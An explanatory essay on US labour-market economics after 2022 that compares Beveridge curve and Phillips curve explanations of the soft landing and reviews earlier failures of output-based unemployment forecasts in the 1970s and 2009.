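In *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us*, Figura and Waller (2024) checked their forecast against data to September 2023. They had also revised their estimates in ways that weakened their case. The new σ of 0.38 makes the curve flatter and increases the predicted rise in unemployment, as vacancies fall from 7 to 4.6 percent, to between 0.85 and 1 percentage point. They also lowered their estimates of past rises in separations, to about 15 percent around 2001 and 30 percent in the Great Recession.

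By August 2023 the vacancy rate had fallen a little over 20 percent from its peak, a drop that had never happened outside a recession. The revised model implied that unemployment would rise by 0.6 percentage points, but it rose by only 0.2. Three measures of layoffs had barely moved. The one closest to the model's separation rate had fallen by about 5 percent, enough to lower unemployment by around 0.3 points, which accounts for most of the 0.4-point gap.

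Payden & Rygel's *US job openings and unemployment* (2024) notes that by July 2024 the vacancy rate had dropped from 7.4 to 4.9 percent and unemployment had risen by half a point. Starting from the 3.6 percent unemployment of March 2022, the steady-state equation gives a rise of 0.65 points with σ at 0.3 and almost 1 point with σ at 0.38. The steep curve was therefore roughly right but slightly overpredicted the rise in unemployment. A separation rate 3 to 7 percent lower than in 2022 would account for the difference between the predicted and actual rises.

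Figura and Waller found that vacancies fell sharply with little or no rise in unemployment in all four US regions, and with modest rises in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, although the latest British figures suggested that the Beveridge curve there was flattening. The similar pattern abroad makes a purely American explanation less likely.

They were less sure why layoffs had stayed so low, and offered three possibilities:

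- Layoffs normally respond weakly to a mild slowdown. Separations account for about a third of the cyclical movement in unemployment, so the fall in job finding up to 2023 should have brought only enough layoffs to add about 0.2 points.
- Employers who had struggled to fill jobs in 2021 and 2022 may have kept workers they would once have let go, for fear of not being able to replace them. Economists call this labour hoarding.
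- The pandemic may have caused a burst of layoffs as work moved between industries. As that burst faded, it would have offset any new layoffs from weaker demand.

Weak response and labour hoarding would presumably recur if an extremely tight labour market cooled again, but the fading of a pandemic burst would not. A simpler explanation, which Figura and Waller mention only in passing, is that profits stayed high. Output grew much faster in 2023 than Fed officials had expected, so few firms faced the collapse in sales that usually leads to mass layoffs. If this explanation is right, forecasters overpredicted layoffs largely because they underpredicted growth.

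### Better matching, or fewer people changing jobs

Both sides in 2022 had assumed some loss of matching efficiency. If that loss was temporary, the Beveridge curve could have moved back inward, allowing vacancies to fall without any rise in unemployment. Mongey measured efficiency from data on hiring, separations, vacancies and unemployment, and found that by late 2022 it was already close to its level before the pandemic. After the 2007–2009 recession, efficiency had stayed 20 percent lower for more than four years. Bok, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed also pointed to high rates of job matching in *Finding a Soft Landing along the Beveridge Curve* (2022). Mongey's result weakens the case that the curve had shifted out for good, but it also leaves little room for a later improvement in matching to explain the fall in vacancies.

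A more specific version concerns people who change jobs without being unemployed. The share of workers quitting each month reached a record 3 percent in the spring of 2022. *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge-Curve Shifts* (Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues, 2023) argues that unemployed people therefore faced more competition for each opening, which pushed the Beveridge curve outward, and that employers posted more openings because there were more candidates to attract. When workers became less eager to move, the curve shifted back inward and employers withdrew vacancies, and the effects on the unemployment rate roughly cancelled out.

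Anton Cheremukhin and Paulina Restrepo-Echavarria of the St. Louis Fed split vacancies into those aimed at the unemployed and those aimed at people who already had jobs. They attributed the outward shift of the Beveridge curve to the second group, as Employ America's *The Argument for a Recession Is Built on Weak Links* explained in 2022. An employer who gives up trying to poach a competitor's staff withdraws a vacancy without putting anyone out of work. Roosevelt Institute's *Why Unemployment Can Stay Low While We Fight Inflation* reported that a curve drawn with quits in place of vacancies showed hardly any structural shift by the time the quits rate had eased to 2.7 percent.

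### Labour supply and immigration

The labour force has a fixed size in the matching model, but the real one shrank in the pandemic, when immigration and participation both fell, and then grew quickly. Net immigration was 3.3 million in 2023, against an average of 919,000 a year in the 2010s, according to figures the economist Scott Sumner quoted on Econlib. In February 2024 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the labour force that year would be 1.7 million larger than the office had forecast a year earlier. Sumner counts immigration as one of three reasons the US avoided a recession, because it slowed wage growth without job losses.

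However, immigration cannot account for most of the fall in openings, which was about 4.4 million. Even if all 1.7 million extra workers had filled jobs that would otherwise have stayed open, they would explain less than two-fifths of it. The true share is probably smaller, because new arrivals also spend money, which creates jobs. New arrivals who are still looking for work also add to unemployment, as they did in 2024. Immigration better explains how employment could grow so fast in 2023 than why the unemployment rate stayed low.

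Brave, Crust and colleagues (2026) look at labour supply more broadly in *Making Sense of Labor-Market Indicators Amid Data Imperfections*, a study for the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity. They used a statistical method to reduce 94 monthly indicators for 1960 to 2026, including payrolls, vacancies, quits and wages, to five common movements. They then combined these movements into five factors constrained to match textbook predictions. For example, a rise in labour demand has to come with lower unemployment and more vacancies. Four of the factors measure labour demand, matching efficiency, long-run labour supply (which mostly follows population growth) and short-run labour supply (which reflects participation and job search). The fifth collects what is left over. Together the factors account for 77 percent of the variation in the indicators.

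From the middle of 2022 labour demand fell by about as much as it does in recessions, but more slowly. Short-run labour supply fell too, which limited the rise in unemployment as hiring weakened. The unemployment rate rose from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.4 percent in February 2026. Brave and colleagues consider this combination of falling demand and supply characteristic of a soft landing. They also find that demand explains only about half of the earlier surge in job openings, and they attribute part of the rest to poorer matching between workers and jobs. This matters for the 2022 dispute because openings that had not come from strong labour demand could disappear without a matching fall in demand.

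The study describes the soft landing better than it explains it. Brookings' *Making sense of labor market indicators amid data imperfections* (2026) notes that short-run labour supply usually declines early in a recession too, so it is not unusual for supply to fall alongside demand, but it is unusual that supply was still low years later. The demand factor also contains no output data, so it could fall as much in 2023 as it would in a recession while the economy grew by 3 percent. The factor may have fallen that far partly because it started exceptionally high.

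In *Comments on “Making Sense of Labor Market Indicators Amid Data Imperfections”*, given at the Brookings conference, Philadelphia Fed economist Fujita (2026) stressed that the method does not identify causes. Fujita added that every factor except demand behaves notably differently when the data cover different periods. The short-run supply factor, on which the explanation of the soft landing depends, is therefore among the less reliable parts of the study. In *Discussion of “Making Sense of Labor Market Indicators Amid Data Imperfections”*, the other discussant, Shapiro (2026), pointed out that AI could appear as any of the five factors, depending on how it interacts with the labour market. A drop in the demand factor would not, on its own, show that AI was eliminating jobs.

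### Which data could separate the explanations

Unemployment and vacancy figures are not enough to choose between these accounts. In the steady-state equation they determine only the ratio s/μ, so a 5 percent fall in separations and a 5 percent improvement in matching look the same on a chart. A near-vertical run of points can come from one steep curve, from shifts that offset each other, or from the lack of any stable relation. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, took the last view in *Beveridge Curve Slope Missing in Action*. He found nothing between the spring of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 that deserved to be called a Beveridge slope, though he thought the earlier bet on a recession had been reasonable.

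Data on flows between jobs, unemployment and inactivity can do more.

| Explanation | What should also be true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | Job finding by the unemployed falls a little, in line with vacancies per job seeker | Monthly moves from unemployment into work |
| Better matching, or less poaching | Job finding holds up better than vacancies per job seeker imply | The same moves, plus job-to-job moves and vacancies split by whom they target |
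| Labour hoarding | Firms with past hiring trouble lay off fewer people when sales weaken | Layoffs, sales and earlier vacancies for individual firms |
| Lower short-run labour supply | More people stop looking for work, or fewer start | Moves between unemployment and inactivity |
| Immigration | Employment and the labour force grow faster than first estimates suggest | Revised population figures |

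Data on worker flows up to September 2023 support the steep curve. Figura and Waller found that job finding had fallen about as much as their equation implied, with little change in matching efficiency since early 2022. They also found that steady-state unemployment changed by about the same amount whether or not they included movements in and out of the labour force. If a retreat from job search had been holding unemployment down in that period, the two calculations should have differed. This suggests that labour supply was not the main reason the first part of the landing was soft, though it does not contradict Brave and colleagues about later years.

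This evidence is limited because Figura and Waller estimated σ on data from 2010 to 2019, when vacancies were never as plentiful as in 2022. If the true σ is larger than 0.38 when the ratio of vacancies to unemployment is that high, job finding should have fallen further than it did, and matching must have improved after all. Quits and moves between jobs did fall sharply over the same months, as Barlevy and colleagues' account requires, but a cooling labour market would also reduce them. A steep Beveridge curve and less poaching may both have contributed, and we can't tell from a single episode how much each did.

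Labor hoarding remains the least settled explanation. In October 2025 Waller said business contacts were telling him that firms were keeping workers but not replacing those who left. Firms that were hoarding labor would do this, but so would firms that had stopped growing. Total layoffs don't show whether firms kept workers because they feared another shortage or because their sales gave them no reason to cut. Researchers could use records for individual firms to separate the two, by comparing employers that had similar sales in 2023 and 2024 but different degrees of trouble hiring in 2021 and 2022.

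## Why did inflation fall without a recession?

Between June 2022 and the end of 2024, US inflation fell by 4.6 percentage points while unemployment rose by half a point. With a Phillips curve slope of 0.4, that rise lowers inflation by only 0.2 points, which leaves 4.4 points to explain. The supply shocks may have faded, the slope may be much larger when workers are scarce, people may have come to expect less inflation, or the natural rate of unemployment may have dropped. Economists have built models around each possibility, and several fit the data well.

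### Price shocks that faded

Blanchard had argued in 2022 that unemployment would have to rise a good deal. A year later he and Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, traced most of the inflation to product markets. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, use four equations:

- Wages rise with expected inflation, with the number of vacancies per unemployed person (V/U), and with any attempt by workers to win back purchasing power that unexpected inflation has cost them.
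- Prices rise with wages, with energy and food prices, and with shortages, which they measure by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage".
- Inflation expected over the next year is a weighted average of long-run expectations and recent inflation.
- Long-run expectations drift slowly toward actual inflation.

The wage equation and the two expectations equations were estimated on data for 1990 to 2019, so the pandemic years test them on data they were not fitted to. Workers recovered almost none of the purchasing power they had lost. Expectations also reacted little. A year in which inflation is one percentage point higher directly adds about 0.12 points to one-year expectations and less than 0.03 points to ten-year expectations. A jump in energy or food prices therefore raises inflation sharply, but most of the effect is gone a quarter later.

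A tight labour market raises inflation slowly, and the effect does not fade. If V/U rises permanently by 0.59, inflation is 0.7 percentage points higher after six quarters and 1 point higher after twelve, and it keeps climbing by about 0.15 points a year.

Bernanke and Blanchard estimated how much each cause contributed to pandemic inflation. Shortages were the main source in the second quarter of 2021. Energy prices explained much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022 and much of the decline in the second half of 2022. Labour market conditions lowered inflation at first and still accounted for only a minority of excess inflation in early 2023. Most of the excess could therefore disappear without any job losses.

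Bernanke and Blanchard projected inflation under three paths for the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed workers (V/U) over the two years from spring 2023. If the ratio stayed near 1.8, inflation would not come down at all. If it fell to 1.2, consumer price inflation would reach about 2.7 percent, which is close to the Fed's target after subtracting the usual gap between CPI and PCE inflation. If it fell to 0.8, consumer price inflation would be close to 2 percent. By the end of 2024 the ratio was about 1.1 and PCE inflation was about 2.5 percent, so the middle projection did well.

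They gave two estimates of the unemployment that would go with it. At a ratio of 1.2, unemployment would be 3.6 percent if the Beveridge curve returned to its pre-pandemic position and 4.3 percent if it stayed where it was in early 2023. At a ratio of 1.1, their formula gives 3.8 and 4.5 percent. Actual unemployment was 4.1 percent, roughly midway between those two figures.

The price equation is the weak part of the model. Google searches for "shortage" had barely varied before the pandemic, so Bernanke and Blanchard had to estimate this equation on data that included the pandemic. They also tried other measures of supply problems, such as delivery times and shipping costs, and kept the searches because they explained inflation best, so the searches were bound to fit the episode. However, the other coefficients in the price equation are much the same without the pandemic years, and the wage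 equation, which was estimated without those years, predicted wage growth up to early 2023 reasonably well.

They also take energy and food prices as given, although demand affects both, as Bernanke and Blanchard acknowledge. Bernanke and Blanchard extracted the common movement in the prices of 19 commodities, reasoning that bad harvests and mine closures affect one commodity at a time while world demand affects them all. Energy prices followed the common movement closely. Bernanke and Blanchard conclude that excess demand set off the inflation, mostly by raising prices relative to wages. "Supply repair" is therefore an imprecise name for their account, since some of the pressure that faded was demand for goods that producers could not make fast enough. Their 2025 version reaches the same conclusions.

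In *A retrospective look at inflation* (2023), Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that concentrates on workers' interests, gives demand a smaller role. He describes large shocks followed by ripple effects, as workers with unusual bargaining power won raises that partly made up for higher prices. Wages rose more slowly than prices, so they dampened inflation. His best evidence is that high inflation came with wide profit margins in 2022, whereas a tight economy went with thinner margins in the 11 other business cycles since the Second World War.

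Bivens also points out that the output gap was ordinary. Even after he lowered potential output to allow for the pandemic's damage, the gap peaked at 2.2 percent in early 2023. It was 2.3 percent at the end of 1998, when inflation was low. His series reached 5.6 percent in 1966, but that is a poor example of a harmless gap because inflation took off in the late 1960s. Without his adjustment, the gap for early 2023 is −0.9 percent. The estimate is weak evidence of how strong demand was because it changes by about 3 points when potential output is revised.

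### A Phillips curve that bends

Bernanke and Blanchard measure labour costs by average wages. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson object that a firm that wants to produce more has to pay the wages of new hires, and in 2021 and 2022 pay rose much faster for people who changed jobs than for those who stayed. Bernanke and Blanchard's wage equation fits the data well, but that does not resolve the objection, because they fitted it to average wages.

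In *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, a paper for the Fed's 2024 Jackson Hole conference, Benigno and Eggertsson propose a Phillips curve shaped like a backwards L. It is nearly flat when there are more job seekers than vacancies and steep when there are fewer. The explanation goes back to Phillips. Workers resist pay cuts, so wages fall slowly when unemployment is high, but employers who cannot find staff raise wages quickly.

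In data since 2009, the slope of core inflation against the logarithm of V/U, the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed workers, is 0.52 below the bend in the curve and 5.35 above it. V/U fell from 2 in March 2022 to about 1.1 at the end of 2024, staying above the bend. That is a fall of 0.6 in the logarithm, which implies a 3.2-point fall in inflation with the steep slope and a 0.3-point fall with the flat one. Core consumer price inflation fell from a peak of 6.2 percent, by Benigno and Eggertsson's measure, to a little over 3 percent, so the steep slope could account for the entire decline.

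They don't claim that much for it. They attribute about two-thirds of the surge in inflation to demand and one-third to supply, and in their decomposition falling costs explain a significant part of the early decline. The two causes are hard to separate in this model because a labour shortage magnifies supply shocks. When V/U is below 1, they find no statistically significant effect of supply shocks on core inflation.

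The slope of 5.35 was estimated largely from the years it is supposed to explain, so the close match is partly a result of the estimation. But Benigno and Eggertsson's main prediction in *It's Baaack* was that the right monetary policy could lower inflation without a significant recession, and they published it in April 2023, when core inflation was still above 5 percent.

They also found that five of the six surges in US inflation since 1913 came when there were more vacancies than job seekers. The exception was the 1970s. In the late 1960s, unlike in the recent episode, inflation kept rising even as the ratio of vacancies to job seekers fell, because people had come to expect it. A steep Phillips curve therefore lets inflation fall with little rise in unemployment only if inflation expectations stay stable.

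Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, dispute that the curve bends at all. Using quarterly data for 19 US metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2024, they first found the same bend, with the slope steeper by 2.9 where vacancies outnumbered job seekers. They then added a separate control for each quarter, which removes effects shared by all the cities, such as those of national inflation expectations or a rise in oil prices. The extra slope became −0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If scarce workers cause the bend, inflation should have been disproportionately high in the cities where workers were scarcest, and it was not.

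In national data, the explanation for the fall in inflation depends on which measure of inflation expectations goes into the Phillips curve. The curve's slope steepens by 4.05 with an expert measure from the Cleveland Fed, which hardly moved in the pandemic, but by only 0.01 with the University of Michigan's survey of households. With the household survey, the fall in vacancies per unemployed worker (V/U) from 2 to 1.1 lowers inflation by less than half a percentage point.

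Neither test is decisive. Beaudry and colleagues concede that the bend may exist only at the national level. Their city vacancy figures are also population-weighted averages of state figures, and errors in measuring tightness would tend to hide a bend. Controlling for household expectations may remove some of the inflation that a tight labour market caused, because households probably judge future inflation partly by the prices they are paying now. Beaudry and colleagues can reply that households and firms forecast better than the experts between 2018 and 2023, with a typical error of 1.3 to 2.4 points against 2.8 or 2.9. That makes their expectations a more credible guide to behaviour, but it does not show which expectations firms act on when they set prices.

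The Phillips curve could also bend for reasons unrelated to workers. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026), on the euro area, describes models in which a large rise in costs squeezes profit margins and leads firms to change prices more often. In these models, the curve steepens whenever costs jump, regardless of the number of vacancies. Lorenzoni and Werning (2024), in their *Discussion* of Benigno and Eggertsson's paper, asked whether labour or other inputs were in short supply, and pointed to shipping costs.

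### Expectations that came back down

If the Phillips curve does not bend, it is very flat. A leading estimate, by Hazell, Herreño, Nakamura and Steinsson, compares US states so that national inflation expectations cancel out. Benigno and Eggertsson calculate that, on this estimate, reducing inflation by 4.2 percentage points would take 12.2 points of extra unemployment. Unemployment rose far less than that, so if the curve is flat, something other than unemployment must explain the fall in inflation.

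Hazell (2024), in a *Comment* on Beaudry, Hou and Portier, accepts their finding that the flat Phillips curve still fits the data after 2020 and that higher expected inflation was the proximate cause of the surge. The flat curve also explains why inflation fell so little after 2008, when unemployment was very high, and why it rose so little in the late 1990s and late 2010s, when unemployment was low.

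Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2024), in *The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks in Driving Inflation*, offer an explanation for why inflation expectations rose and fell. They assume that people cannot tell whether a price rise is limited to one industry or affects the whole economy. When supply shocks hit many industries together, people therefore infer that general inflation has risen and expect more of it.

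Chodorow-Reich (2024), in a *Discussion* of the paper, reduced the mechanism to two lines of algebra. Measure inflation as its distance from the target. Suppose the Phillips curve is completely flat, so that inflation equals expected inflation plus a supply shock, and suppose people expect half of current inflation plus 0.3 times last period's. Then

π = πᵉ + v, with πᵉ = 0.5π + 0.3π₋₁, which gives π = 2v + 0.6π₋₁

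A 2-point shock that lasts one period raises inflation by 4 points. In the next three periods, inflation is 2.4, 1.4 and 0.9 points above target. Unemployment does not change as inflation rises or falls.

The weights reflect the Fed's credibility. In this example they add up to 0.8, so people always expect inflation to move partway back toward the target. If the weight on past inflation were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the weights would add up to 1, the equation would become π = 2v + π₋₁, and inflation would stay 4 points too high indefinitely. Bernanke and Blanchard's *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies* (2024) uses a different method and similarly finds that the effects of supply shocks did not persist as they had in the 1970s, partly because people believed in central banks' inflation targets.

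When Beaudry, Hou and Portier presented their work, Steinsson, who helped produce the flat estimate, complained that the discussion had hardly mentioned monetary policy. According to the NBER's record of the session, he asked whether anyone can think about inflation without it. The Beaudry, Hou and Portier model assumes a path for employment and no action by the Fed. They can answer that in the model expectations subside once the shocks stop, so no visible action is needed. But people presumably expected inflation to return to 2 percent because they thought the Fed would act if it did not. In that case, the rate rises of 2022 and 2023 may have mattered a great deal by confirming that belief, without visibly affecting the unemployment figures.

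A related account relies on expectations about the labour market rather than about prices. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, in *The Unemployment-Inflation Tradeoff Revisited*, estimate that the natural rate of unemployment rose quickly after the pandemic, leaving actual unemployment far below it, which added to inflation. In their model, inflation fell in 2022 and 2023 because people expected the gap to close, partly through higher unemployment and partly through a gradual fall in the natural rate, which requires no job losses. But an estimate of the natural rate that rises when inflation is unexpectedly high and falls when it is unexpectedly low can fit almost any episode.

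### Demand, and what the Fed's rate rises did

In *The drivers of post-pandemic inflation*, Giannone and Primiceri (2024) classify shocks as demand or supply, rather than by which term of the Phillips curve they moved. A demand shock moves output and inflation in the same direction, and a supply shock moves them in opposite directions. They find that unexpectedly strong demand caused most of the inflation in both the United States and the euro area, while adverse supply shocks held down output more than they raised prices. In their slides, they add that output would have been substantially lower if the European Central Bank had kept inflation near 2 percent.

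One answer to Bivens is that if demand is strong while supply is damaged, output can look normal even though demand far exceeds what the economy can produce.

The similarity between the two regions is hard to reconcile with their results, however. The United States spent much more on pandemic relief than the euro area did, and the war in Ukraine hit European energy supplies much harder, yet inflation followed nearly the same path in both. The results fit this pattern only if demand means spending from any source, including households that had saved during lockdowns and were free to go out again. That definition is reasonable, but it means a demand shock in their results is not the same as government stimulus. The direction test also has trouble with a shift in spending from services to goods, which can push prices up even if total spending does not change. By Bernanke and Blanchard's figures,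 durable goods went from about 10 to 13 percent of US consumer spending.

Demand may have driven inflation up without being the main reason it fell. In 2023, US output grew 2.6 points faster than Fed officials had forecast and core inflation was 0.3 points lower than they had forecast, the pattern a favourable supply shock would produce. The simplest reading is that supply recovered while excess demand faded. Both changes lowered inflation, and the supply recovery raised output even as weaker demand reduced it.

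In the Fed's FRB/US model, raising the policy rate by 1 percentage point lowers inflation by at most 0.08 points. Scaling that up to the Fed's actual increase of about 5.3 points gives 0.4 points, less than a tenth of the fall in inflation. The comparison is rough because the rate increase in the model experiment fades, while the Fed kept its rate above 5 percent for more than a year. Still, if the Fed caused most of the disinflation, it must have done so through a stronger mechanism than the standard one.

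Benigno and Eggertsson argue that high interest rates helped lower inflation by reducing vacancies, because on the steep part of their Phillips curve even a small fall in vacancies lowers inflation substantially. Bernanke and Blanchard estimate that the Fed did little to reduce the inflation caused by energy prices and shortages, but that the labour market had to cool for inflation to fall the rest of the way. Bivens thinks the effect of the rate rises is unclear, since most measures of employment strengthened in the first year of the rises. He had expected them to slow the economy much more, and suggests that three laws subsidising infrastructure, semiconductors and clean energy kept up the investment that high rates usually depress.

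### Why one landing cannot decide

Vacancies, household expectations, energy prices and shortages all rose in 2021 and 2022 and then fell, so a statistical model can attribute the fall in inflation to any one of them, depending on which it includes and how it measures them. Most of the observations since 2000 with more vacancies than job seekers date from after 2021, so the evidence for a bend in the Phillips curve rests mainly on one recent episode and the late 1960s. Dupraz (2023), in a discussion of *It's Baaack*, suggested that even someone who doubted the bend in 2019 would have had the 1960s as a precedent.

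The dispute also predates the pandemic. In 2017 the Boston Fed's *Inflation Expectations and Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve* examined why inflation had fallen so little after 2008. A curved Phillips curve could explain it, and consumers' expectations could partly explain it. The relative importance of the two explanations depended on which inflation measure the researchers used. In 2025, with data from the largest inflation in four decades, Beaudry, Hou and Portier still described the two views as "hard to disentangle".

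The explanations do lead to different predictions. The table shows what each implies for a large rise in costs across many industries when workers are plentiful.

| Explanation of the soft landing | Effect of the new shock on inflation | What the central bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Price shocks faded | Sharp rise, mostly gone soon after costs stop rising | Wait, provided expectations hold |
| The curve is steep only when workers are scarce | Little effect on core inflation | Very little |
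| Household expectations rose and fell | Large rise that lasts after the shock has ended | Respond forcefully |
| Demand drove the surge | Modest rise, with a larger fall in output | Accept some inflation or lose more output |

Beaudry, Hou and Portier worry most about the difference between the second and third rows. If a central bank wrongly believed that the Phillips curve bends, it would wait for inflation to go away while households came to expect more of it.

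The explanations also differ on how far 2022 is a guide to disinflations that start from a looser labour market. Suppose core inflation is 2 points too high when there is one vacancy per job seeker, the point where Benigno and Eggertsson's curve bends. Below that point the slope is 0.52. Counting only the direct effect, V/U would have to fall to about 0.02, or one vacancy for every 47 job seekers, for slack alone to remove the excess inflation. That is far below anything on record. A reader who accepts their explanation of the soft landing should therefore expect the next one to be much harder, unless costs or expectations fall on their own. In August 2024, when V/U was 1.2, Benigno and Eggertsson thought the Fed was in more danger of causing a hard landing by easing too slowly than of reviving inflation by easing too soon.

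The 2025 tariffs came close to the experiment in the table, because they raised costs in many industries when there was about one vacancy per job seeker. Prices rose, which is some evidence against the view that such shocks hardly matter outside a labour shortage. But by 2026 data-centre construction was also adding to demand, so the possible causes overlap again.

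## How have output-based forecasts of unemployment failed before?

The equations behind the 2022 forecasts had failed several times before, for different reasons and in different directions. In the 1970s economists overestimated potential output, and the Phillips curve shifted once governments tried to exploit it. In 2009 US unemployment rose twice as far as Okun's law implied.

### Potential output in the 1970s

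US output grew an average of 4.2 percent a year between 1950 and 1969, and the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, assumed that potential output would keep growing at about that pace. Its estimate was 4 percent until the end of 1969 and 4.3 percent in 1970. But productivity growth had begun to slow in the late 1960s, and from 1970 to 1998 output grew only 2.8 percent a year. The council lowered its estimate slowly, to 4 percent in 1974, 3.5 percent in 1977 and 3 percent in 1979. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), Athanasios Orphanides, then a Fed economist, reconstructed these estimates from publications of the time to establish what policymakers could have known.

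Errors in the estimated growth rate of potential output accumulate. If potential output grows by 3 percent a year and the official estimate is 4.3 percent, the estimated level is 6.5 percent too high after five years. The council also assumed a natural rate of unemployment of 4 percent, while later estimates were near 6. Economists then applied Okun's law at three points of output to one of unemployment, so a 2-point error in the natural rate made output look 6 percent further below potential than it was. Early figures for actual output were also too low, which accounts for up to 5 points of the 1975 error. Orphanides finds that the official figures overstated the output shortfall by a total of about 2 points in 1969 and more than 10 in 1975.

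Anyone who trusted those figures would have expected unemployment to return to 4 percent as demand recovered, with no rise in inflation. The Fed set interest rates on much the same view. In *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (2001), Orphanides worked out what this cost. Suppose the Fed raises its rate by β points for each extra point of expected inflation and by γ points for each extra point of the output gap. If it believes output is x percent weaker, relative to potential, than it really is, it sets the rate γx points too low. Inflation then rises until the Fed's response to inflation makes up the difference. One point of each rate rise only keeps pace with inflation, so inflation settles above its target by

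γx / (β − 1)

For the years up to mid-1979, the ratio γ/(β − 1) was about 0.9 and the average error x was 4.9 percent. Multiplying them gives inflation 4.4 points above target, so a Fed that aimed at 2 percent would have ended up above 6 percent.

The same mistake affects the growth form of Okun's law in the opposite direction. When potential growth drops from 4.3 to 3 percent, 3 percent growth holds unemployment steady, but an equation with the old constant and a coefficient of −0.4 predicts a rise of about 0.5 points a year. For any given rate of growth, the law therefore predicts too much unemployment after a productivity slowdown and would predict too little after a speed-up, such as AI might bring.

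Economists still have trouble measuring the output gap in real time. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* compares first estimates of the US output gap since 1993 with the 2026 estimates for the same quarters. Over 111 quarters, the average absolute revision was 1.2 percentage points, which Okun's law translates into 0.5 or 0.6 points of unemployment. In 21 of those quarters, the two estimates had opposite signs, with one showing slack and the other an economy above potential. The 2026 estimates will be revised too, so the average error in the first estimates may differ from 1.2 points.

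Errors of that size matter more because they persist from quarter to quarter instead of cancelling out. From 2002 to 2014, every first estimate made the economy look weaker than it does now, by 1.5 points on average. For the next five years first estimates made it look stronger, and in 2021 they again made it look weaker, showing slack in an economy that was probably overheating. The usual methods draw a smooth trend through past output, and at the end of the data they cannot distinguish a new trend from a temporary swing. According to Money and Banking, they eventually adjust to a one-time gain in capacity but lag behind a change in the growth rate for years. The gap is therefore least reliable when a forecaster needs it. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, by Orphanides and van Norden, shows that many versions of the gap predict inflation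 well in hindsight but do much worse with the data available at the time.

### A Phillips curve that moved

In 1960 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, quoted in DeLong (1997), guessed that keeping US unemployment at 3 percent might require inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year. They presented the Phillips curve as a menu of choices for policymakers, but warned that the curve might shift. By 1970, forecasters had dropped that warning. According to Lucas and Thomas Sargent, quoted in *What did Lucas and Sargent mean* (2015), the leading econometric models of 1970 predicted that sustained inflation of 4 percent would go with unemployment below 4 percent, and the builders of those models recommended policies to bring this about. Inflation passed 10 percent in 1974, and unemployment reached 9 percent the following year. *The History of the Phillips Curve* (2011) describes the result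 as apparent "wreckage", because inflation and unemployment rose together over the decade instead of moving in opposite directions as the curve predicted.

The Phillips curve with expected inflation added shows what went wrong. Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6 percent, each point of unemployment below that rate adds 0.4 points to inflation, and people expect 1 percent inflation after years of stable prices. Holding unemployment at 4 percent gives inflation of 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 percent, and an economist who fits a line to such data will conclude that 1.8 percent inflation can keep unemployment at 4 percent permanently. But once people expect 1.8 percent inflation, the same unemployment rate brings 2.6 percent. Inflation keeps rising by 0.8 points a year and reaches 5 percent in the fifth year. If the government instead holds inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect that rate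 and unemployment returns to 6 percent.

This is an example of the Lucas critique. Workers in the 1950s and early 1960s accepted wages on the assumption that prices would be fairly stable, and the model builders fitted their equations to those decisions. Once a government set out to run permanent inflation, workers could no longer assume stable prices, and the fitted relation no longer held. More data from the earlier period would not have helped, because nobody had tried the policy then.

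The Lucas critique does not specify how far or how soon a relation will shift. Volcker's change of policy in October 1979 was a good test. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial shift in the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond traders have reason to revise their expectations within hours, while firms and unions presumably waited to see whether the Fed would follow through. Expectations were only one of the problems in the 1970s, when oil prices also jumped and policymakers misjudged potential output.

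The 2022 forecasts may contain the same mistake in the opposite direction. Summers's figures implied a sacrifice ratio close to that of the Volcker years, when people had good reason to expect high inflation to continue. If households and firms in 2022 trusted the Fed to return inflation to 2 percent, a ratio from the early 1980s reflected expectations that people no longer held.

### Unemployment in 2009

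In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economic advisers to President-elect Obama, published a forecast for the stimulus he was proposing. They expected unemployment to be about 8.8 percent at the end of 2010 without the stimulus. With it, they expected unemployment to stay at or below roughly 8 percent and fall to 7.0 percent by then. They estimated that the package would raise output by 3.7 percent, so the 1.8-point difference in unemployment implies an Okun's coefficient of −0.49, the textbook value. Unemployment was above 8 percent by February, before Congress had passed the stimulus, and reached 9.5 percent in June.

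Critics said this proved that the stimulus had failed. Romer replied in *Not My Father's Recession* (2010) that such a forecast combines a prediction of what would happen without the policy with an estimate of the policy's effect. Unemployment had overshot before the stimulus could have had much effect, so the error was in the first part. Forecasters had underestimated the recession, and unemployment had risen further than the fall in output would normally imply. Fed staff made the same error in December 2008, when they forecast that unemployment would peak at 8.2 percent at the end of 2009, according to Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic*.

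Bad data explain some of the forecast errors. The government first reported that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008, and by September 2010 it had revised the figure to 6.8 percent. Over one quarter, the difference is 0.75 percent of output, or about 0.4 points of unemployment with a coefficient of −0.5, so even a forecaster with perfect equations would have started from the wrong level of output.

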